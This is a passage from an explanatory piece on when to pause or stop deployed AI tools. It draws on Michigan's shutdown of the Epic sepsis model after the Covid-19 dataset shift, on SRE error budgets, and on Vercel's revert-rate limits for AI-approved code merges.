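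*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients at the hospital. The link between fever and bacterial sepsis changed, and the model began to raise spurious alerts. The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off. A chart could have shown the extra alerts, but people had to recognise that the pandemic had undermined the model's assumptions and that waiting would not help.

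Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a more mechanical approach from software operations, the error budget, which limits how much a service may fail. If the target is 99.9% success, the budget is 0.1%. Under an example policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a team that has exceeded its budget over four weeks stops all changes except urgent and security fixes. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. For the invented tool, a coverage target of 98% would allow 40 incomplete reviews among 2,000 in four weeks. If more than 40 were incomplete, the team would stop changing prompts and work on reliability. Error budgets are less suitable for wrong findings, because exceeding one stops new releases but leaves the existing release in use.

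Before letting an AI approve code changes, the web hosting company Vercel decided it would end the experiment if engineers reverted more than 5.1% of changes (three times the normal 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week or if team sentiment turned negative. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes three phases. In the first, a model labeled each change as high or low risk without showing engineers the labels, and the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. In the second, engineers could see the labels and report mistakes. In the third, only low-risk changes could merge without human review. If the model failed, the change went to a human reviewer.

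Vercel never reached these limits. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The 5.1% limit was very loose. If 58% of changes skipped review and the rest kept the normal revert rate, the revert rate for unreviewed changes would have had to reach about 7.6% to trigger it, about 19 times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes. A separate 1% limit for unreviewed changes was much more useful, and the 95% interval for their revert rate stayed below it, with an upper end of 0.6%. Vercel does not define negative sentiment, so two managers could have disagreed about whether the team had reached the limit for it.

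No published field study appears to test whether a particular hold threshold prevents harm. Vercel's limits were never triggered, and the Michigan account gives no numerical limit. A company could randomly assign stricter and looser thresholds to different tools, then compare the number of wrong findings people accepted and the hours lost to holds. But if each tool has two real declines a year, ten tools would take two years to produce 40 holds. Until someone runs such a trial, hold thresholds will rest on cost estimates like those above, and a company should revise them after each hold.
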